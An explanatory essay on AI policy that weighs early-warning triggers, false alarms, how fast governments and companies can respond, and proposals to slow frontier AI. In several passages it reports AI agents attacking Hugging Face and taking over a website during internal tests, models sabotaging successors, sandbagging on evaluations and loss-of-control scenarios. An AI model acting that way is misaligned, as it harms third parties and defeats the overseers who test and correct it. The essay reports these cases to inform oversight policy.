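The best figures are for classifiers that block dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a two-stage system. A small probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous system's. If the previous system added 24% to the computing needed, as the first version did, the new one adds less than 1%.

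In the earlier example of a service with ten million requests a day, the number wrongly blocked each day falls from about 38,000 to at most 5,000. Biologists probably get a disproportionate share of those refusals, since their ordinary questions look most like the forbidden ones. Still, a safeguard that a company adopts too early can come to impose little burden by the time it is needed, so that kind of false alarm is less wasteful than it first appears.

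False alarms do more harm when they cause delays. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, rivals' horizons grow by about 30% during a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November. A company can recover from that, but customers who leave may not come back. Companies also give up a lot when they pause their own use of agents. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. The survey measured how much researchers like the tools rather than how much progress would be lost, but it suggests why companies resist long pauses.

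Nobody has published a good estimate of how far being careful has put a developer behind its competitors. The effect is hard to isolate because companies that delay models for safety also delay them for other reasons, such as bugs or a shortage of chips.

Laws that use training compute as a trigger have applied to models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took nearly four times that many. Anyone can download it, and it has caused no known catastrophe. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. If the largest training runs use four or five times as much compute each year, a run that matches today's largest will use about a twentieth as much compute as the largest run in two years.

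These false alarms impose a fairly light burden, because the EU requires developers to test, secure and report on models that cross its threshold but doesn't ban them. A developer can also argue to the European Commission that its model is an exception. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that governments be able to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses.

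### Were GPT-2 and OpenAI's "High" ratings false alarms?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy.

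OpenAI delayed GPT-2, a research model, by nine months as a precaution, which it presented as an experiment rather than a confident prediction. Fake text did become a real problem once much better models arrived, so GPT-2 is closer to a case where the danger came late than to one where it never came. It still looks like an obvious false alarm today, because it could only do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and the damage to its credibility may have been worse than the delay.

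OpenAI's more recent alarms come from its Preparedness Framework. The framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In July 2025 OpenAI applied that rating to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. The rating brought extra safeguards but did not stop either release.

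OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking in February 2026, also as a precaution. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by September the company had a model at the next level up. The rating was therefore at most a few months early.

### What did the biology trial find?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work of making a virus. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks between June and August 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions at a laboratory near Boston, where they worked on five tasks that stood in for the real process, using a harmless virus.

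The study randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and another 76 to have the internet without AI. Neither group received instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks:

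| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often made mistakes on the task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA.

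Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or even lowered people's chances of success, but it probably did not triple them.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the whole process. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps.

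These results make the High ratings look more cautious than the evidence required, but they do not show that OpenAI was wrong. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine, and people who know how to use these tools may get more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also did not test the models of late 2026. It appeared in February 2026, seven months after the first High rating, so OpenAI could not have waited for it without releasing the models unprotected.

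A cheap safeguard can be worth buying even if AI gives novices only modest help. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year that a novice causes a $500 billion disaster. If AI makes that 1.4 times as likely, it adds 0.04 percentage points to the risk, or $200 million a year in expected damage. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models, the first classifiers would cost $2.4 billion, far more than the damage they could prevent. The newer ones would cost about $84 million, less than half the added expected damage.

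### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence of the harm false alarms do, because there are many warnings and it soon becomes clear which were false. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, compares areas by the share of their warnings that were false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

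Longer notice had an effect of about the same size. Simmons and Sutter therefore concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if doing so also meant more false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in 2011. The meteorologist James Spann was certain that "a high false alarm ratio in 2011 killed people".

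However, surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States suggested that fears of a complacent public were exaggerated. The findings may conflict partly because the surveys relied on what people said they think and do, while Simmons and Sutter counted casualties. They also can't rule out that places with many false alarms differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier.

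People who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, according to a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre (Mackie, 2023). Repeated false alarms do more harm, but openness from the agency responsible helps limit the damage.

That is hard to achieve with AI. If METR's alarm about Anthropic turns out to be false, redactions may keep the public from ever learning why. METR says much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. AI warnings are also harder to check than tornado warnings, which prove right or wrong within the hour. When a company strengthens its security and nobody steals its model, the upgrade may have prevented a theft, or nobody may have attempted one.

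In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The article reports that most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. If Christiano means a 10% chance, there is a 90% chance that neither happens, and many people will then remember his warning as a failed prediction even though he was right to give it.

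Graded triggers should help here too. A company can run extra tests ten times without asking anyone else to sacrifice anything, so those false alarms do little damage to trust. False alarms that lead to a public call for every developer to stop training do much more. The audience for AI triggers is also small, mostly executives and officials, who have time to hear an explanation, though some have a financial reason not to accept it.

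### How do these costs compare with a missed alarm?

Setting a trigger lower reduces the chance of a late response but adds months of precautions. Consider again the developer whose 12-month upgrade has to start when agents reach 198 hours. Suppose the measurement is as noisy as it was for Opus 4.6. When agents really reach 198 hours, these are the chances that the reading falls below the trigger, so that the alarm is late:

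| Trigger | Chance of a late alarm | Extra months of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 198 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 99 hours | 14% | 3.6 |
| 50 hours | 2% | 7.2 |

Suppose there is a 1% chance that agents become dangerous at a task horizon of one work-year, a late alarm leads to the full $500 billion loss, and every 3.6 months of extra precautions cost $1 billion. Lowering the trigger to 99 hours is worthwhile because it prevents $1.8 billion of expected damage, but lowering it again to 50 hours prevents too little, only another $0.6 billion. If the chance of danger is 10%, both steps are worthwhile. The example somewhat overstates the expected damage under the higher triggers, because a developer that misses the signal once would usually catch it on the next model.

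Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the loss it might prevent. If someone values a permanent loss of control at $100 trillion rather than $500 billion, and a pause would still prevent it half the time, the $10 billion pause becomes worthwhile at a 0.02% chance of harm. Critics can fairly object that this reasoning justifies almost any precaution if the loss is large enough, and nobody can measure probabilities that small.

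Besides costing money, a pause by one careful developer can let a less careful one take the lead, and that added risk of catastrophe should be weighed against the risk the pause removes. If pausing lowers the developer's own chance of causing a catastrophe by one percentage point but raises its rivals' by two, the pause makes things worse, however severe the catastrophe would be. Better security and monitoring carry much less of this risk, so a developer can justify starting them on far weaker evidence.

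## What could shorten the response or lengthen the warning?

A government or company that responds faster can set its trigger closer to the danger level, which means fewer false alarms. For example, if the danger level is a work-year and horizons double every 3.6 months, the developer with the 12-month security upgrade has to start when agents reach 198 hours. If the upgrade took six months, the developer could wait until agents reached 630 hours. A 12-month upgrade could also start at 630 hours if AI progress slowed and horizons doubled every 7.2 months.

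A month saved in noticing a danger is worth as much as a month saved in passing a law, and it usually costs less.

### How could governments notice sooner?

The simplest tool is a deadline for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses imminent danger and 15 days to report other critical incidents, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. These rules mean the state learns of a problem sooner after the company does, but the deadline starts only when the company knows. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and months to learn that they had taken over a German website, and a 24-hour deadline would not have shortened either delay. A company can also decide that an incident is too minor to report, and SB 53's maximum fine of $1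 million per violation is small for a frontier developer.

Disclosing internal models would reduce the measurement lag. SB 53 requires large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. At the latest pace, the task horizon grows 1.8-fold in three months. Outsiders learned of one Anthropic model about four months after it finished training. Learning of it within one month would have given them about three more months of warning.

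AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that companies also disclose how they divide their computing power and whether they have trained models to appear safer than they are. But a company that writes its own summary can leave out the worrying part. In August, for example, Anthropic's public report omitted a private admission that research might already have doubled in speed.

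An outside evaluator working inside the company could see the private version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of such evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

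Companies can introduce embedded evaluators quickly. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and they had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI promised to do the same. If evaluators had been at Anthropic in August, they could have questioned the company's reading of its figures within days, whereas METR published its doubts 83 days later. But the evaluators could have told the public only if their contract allowed it, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report.

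Banking also shows how embedded evaluation can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems but had been slow to make the bank fix them. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may also start to share its assumptions, or hope for a job there. Rotating them would help, but the evaluation would lose people who know the company well.

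### Can a government decide before the danger appears?

A legislature can decide in advance what will happen if someone makes a certain finding. American stock exchanges halt trading this way. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes without anyone having to meet. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

The EU AI Act's compute threshold works in a similar way. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching it, and the extra duties then apply without a new vote. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* outlines a similar threshold for AI research. Governments would specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and would give any company that reached that point incentives to move resources to other work.

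Deciding what an AI model can do takes more judgement than seeing that a share index has fallen, and whoever decides may have reasons to delay. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had to decide whether greenhouse gases endangered the public. That December the agency emailed its finding to the White House, where officials declined to open the message. The agency issued a finding two years later, under a new president.

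For AI, the finding may also be secret. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a US executive order asks a small group of national security officials to use a classified test of hacking ability to identify "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models to pass the test, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether officials have ignored a result.

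LawAI, a group that studies AI law, recommends making legal definitions quick and easy to update because any threshold will eventually become obsolete. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, or add other benchmarks, through a delegated act, a rule that the original law lets it write. After the Commission consults national experts and adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

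The Commission could probably add a task-horizon benchmark this way within a year, compared with the 39 months the AI Act took. However, it cannot use this power to create new duties, so a delegated act would help only if the existing duties were adequate but applied to the wrong models.

### How fast are emergency rules?

American agencies can skip the usual comment period if they have good cause. They publish an interim final rule, which can take effect at once, and collect comments afterwards. OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, can also issue an emergency standard for about six months if workers face "grave danger".

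President Biden's administration used both tools against COVID-19. On 9 September 2021 Biden announced that large employers would have to require staff to get vaccinated or tested weekly, and that most health workers would have to get vaccinated. Both rules came out eight weeks later. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's emergency standard for employers but allowed the interim final rule for health workers. The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, not over a disease people could catch anywhere. The health department could already set safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money.

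Eight weeks would fit even within the five months of warning before a work-month horizon. But a fast response helps only if the agency already has clear legal power over the danger. If a regulator tried to stop an AI training run under a law written for something else, it might lose in court as OSHA did. Congress could prevent that by granting a narrow emergency power now, while it has time to debate its limits.

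A new government can also cancel an emergency rule as quickly as its predecessor wrote it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used an interim final rule to restrict exports of AI chips and the weights of advanced models. In May, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the next administration announced that it was scrapping the rule.

Treaties can also include a fast route for changes. Members of the Montreal Protocol can make "adjustments", which tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they cannot all agree, a two-thirds majority can be enough, and the change binds every member without ratification. In London in June 1990, members replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, and this adjustment took effect eight months later. They also added new chemicals to the treaty at that meeting, but this required a formal amendment,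 which countries had to ratify and which took 25 months to enter into force.

An AI treaty could let its members lower a limit on training compute in the same way. Countries would first have to agree on the treaty, and even then, lowering the limit might be too slow if the danger level is a task horizon of one work-month.

### Which responses can be ready in advance?

*How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation, but that rehearsal would make this cheaper and more effective. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing and vetting evaluators in advance, agreeing on what they may see, and trying out each rule on a small scale. The pilot it most favours would require companies to spend 5% to 20% of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. That would give officials time to work out which code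 a company may keep secret, which could otherwise delay the full rule.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue more broadly that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the expertise to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Such preparation shortens the time needed to decide on a response and carry it out, but it is easy to neglect while nothing happens. The United States used up much of its emergency stock of masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

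California is trying to prepare a supply of outside assessors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and Senator McNerney's office calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets out how it will work:

1. A state agency consults working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts.
2. By 1 January 2028 it publishes criteria for "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in AI risk.
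3. Auditors apply, explaining which tests they would use and how they would handle conflicts of interest.
4. The agency can suspend or remove an auditor for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

Companies don't have to hire one of these auditors before developing or releasing a model. If a company does, the audit counts in court as evidence about whether the company caused harm, which may help the company but does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California Assembly committee, would have set up a dedicated safety commission, but the final law gives the job to an existing agency. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

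If horizons keep growing at the latest pace, SB 813's deadline for the criteria will fall about eight months after agents reach a work-month horizon and four months before they reach a work-year horizon. Each auditor's first report to the legislature is due at least a year after the agency approves that auditor. The bill could therefore shorten a later response but is unlikely to help with an early one.

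The auditors' income may also depend on the companies they assess. SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still fear that a harsh report will send the client to a competitor. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the mortgage investments the banks were selling, and many top-rated investments later failed. A government could reduce the pressure by choosing each company's auditor.

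Institutions can decide and act faster if they already have the power to halt a deployment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. His example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft.

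The FAA's record with the Boeing 737 MAX shows how quickly a regulator can use such a power and what can delay it. The agency grounded the aircraft within three days of the second of two similar crashes, in March 2019. But after the first crash, more than four months earlier, it had let the planes keep flying with new instructions for pilots. It had also relied on Boeing employees for much of the aircraft's certification work.

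Regulators have used this kind of power on AI too. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. A halt like that works on a public product that runs on the company's own computers. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were part of OpenAI's internal tests. To protect against loss of control, a power to halt has to cover training and internal use as well.

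### Could governments and companies slow AI progress?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to IFP, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wanted the tools for a slowdown but did not ask for an immediate one.

Amodei went further in September, writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

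To gain that time, developers would have to lengthen the doubling time from its current 3.6 months:

| Danger level | Doubling time needed to gain one year | Doubling time needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 9.4 months | 15 months |
| Work-year | 5.7 months | 7.9 months |

Amodei says progress would still seem fast. This is plausible if agents become dangerous once they can do tasks that take a person a year of work, and if one extra year is enough. But gaining a year before agents can do tasks that take a person a month of work would require developers to slow down at once, and progress would have to be slower than the seven-month doubling time METR measured between 2019 and early 2025.

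An extra year of warning would give a developer time to finish its 12-month upgrade before AI task horizons reach a work-month, but the EU still would not have time to repeat a 39-month legislative process before either danger level.

In November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

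The AI Futures Project has more detailed proposals. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving to better but harder ones:

- A temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. Publishing the work would discourage companies from using that share to gain an advantage.
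- A delay on the models that companies use for AI research, so that they could use only models at least nine months old. Customers might then get new models before the company's own researchers, which would help outsiders notice dangers sooner.
- A risk ceiling, such as a 1% chance of permanent catastrophe per company per month, judged by several outside assessors.

The Project prefers the ceiling in principle because it rewards safety directly. A company could keep improving its models if it showed that doing so was safe, but would have to stop using a model that it caught sabotaging its successor. But the example figure is extremely high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure is one in a billion per flight hour.

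### Li Gan's test of ceilings and deadlines

A risk ceiling can require a long wait, during which a rival may catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to limit the delay. Li Gan, who also modelled how long a pause between countries could last, bases his main example on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements:

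- At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. The chance of catastrophe on the way is 75%.
- Computing power doubles every six months. A company normally spends 50% of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers.
- The ceiling is a risk of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.
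- No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

The result depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. Gan's central value is that a month of it at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later risk. He then works out the least productive it could be:

1. Without any safety research, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times.
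2. If the company spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take about 17.2 months.
3. The company has 30 months in total, made up of the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
4. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57%, as productive as the central value. If it is less productive than that, no policy can keep both promises.

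This is a minimum, because a company that put everything into safety would never build the final model. Gan also finds a policy that works if research is at least 69% as productive as the central value. The company devotes the first year entirely to safety, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

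| Lowest productivity the government cannot rule out | Can it promise both? | Loss to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the central value | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% of the value of AI services |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

The policies in the last two rows both leave an 8% chance of catastrophe if productivity is exactly as low as the government feared. Gan's average loss of 13% looks modest only because normal service resumes after 30 months in which customers get nothing. A company that depends on sales could hardly survive those months without public money. At the central value, a policy with a smaller loss cuts customers off for only 7.5 months and then gives them 39% of the computing power.

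Minimum shares of computing power and fixed pauses set the delay in advance, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. If the research achieves nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. A risk ceiling instead makes the company wait for protection, but if research is half as productive as expected, the wait grows to 25 months, about twice as long as the rival allows.

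Gan's example is also relevant to Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. If better models triple the productivity of safety research, and half of what researchers learn early on stops applying, the best time for a 12-month pause is 9.2 months after AI automates coding. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. Waiting for better models helps a little in this case, but a government that waits may miss its chance to pause.

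Gan assumes that companies obey the rule and that somebody can measure the monthly risk. Most of his calculations also assume that everything researchers learn from early models protects later ones. If half of that knowledge stops applying to later models, the policy that starts with safety research no longer works at the central value. Even if the monthly risk never exceeded the limit, staying right at it for 30 months would still bring a 77% chance of catastrophe. The most useful finding for a government may be that it needs evidence about how much safety research reduces danger before it can honestly promise both safety and speed.

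### What are the main objections?

Quick decisions usually involve fewer people. A delegated act, an emergency rule or a classified threshold moves power from elected legislators to officials, and SB 813 gives some of it to private firms. Legislators can keep more control by debating the trigger and the response beforehand, setting an expiry date and retaining a veto, as the European Parliament does with delegated acts. Doing nothing would be no more democratic if it let a few executives set the pace of AI. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should set that pace.

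Officials could also abuse these powers to favour one company or punish another. The AI Futures Project regards this as a weakness of risk ceilings, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Minimum shares of computing power apply equally to every company, and a violation is easier to prove. Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four dangers he names and add protections against political favouritism. Companies will also pressure the assessors, and averaging several assessors' estimates would make it harder for a company to get its way by persuading just one.

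A fast rule can do damage if its measure or its trigger is wrong. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading when shares fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the market closed early twice in four days. Regulators then suspended the rule. AI developers might rush to finish a training run before a limit applied, or train a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch a model trained to do badly by giving it extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

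The measurements are not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a frontier developer's proposed federal framework and found that it gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the testing methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Governments would have to develop most of these, which is a good reason to begin with rules that need little measurement, such as reporting and access for evaluators.

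Another worry is that a country that slows down alone will fall behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn a lot from American models and methods. It adds that companies could use the time to stop rivals from stealing their best work. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. This makes a pause of several months defensible, but the argument gets weaker as the pause approaches a year. An American company that slowed down alone would have even less time before its American rivals overtook it. Competitors that agreed to slow down might break competition law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support for this reason.

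Extra time also helps only if companies use it well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the superintelligence it is racing to build. If he is right, a year spent following those standards more carefully would not be enough.

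For now, the US government refuses to slow AI down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The newsletter also quotes China's Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. But the US government has supported some ways of noticing danger sooner. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation, and that the administration has agreed to an incident hotline with China.

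That leaves companies to slow down voluntarily. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubts that research will slow. He thinks companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding models back would protect people from misuse, but it would not delay the danger from agents inside the companies. It would also shorten everyone else's warning unless evaluators had access to those models.
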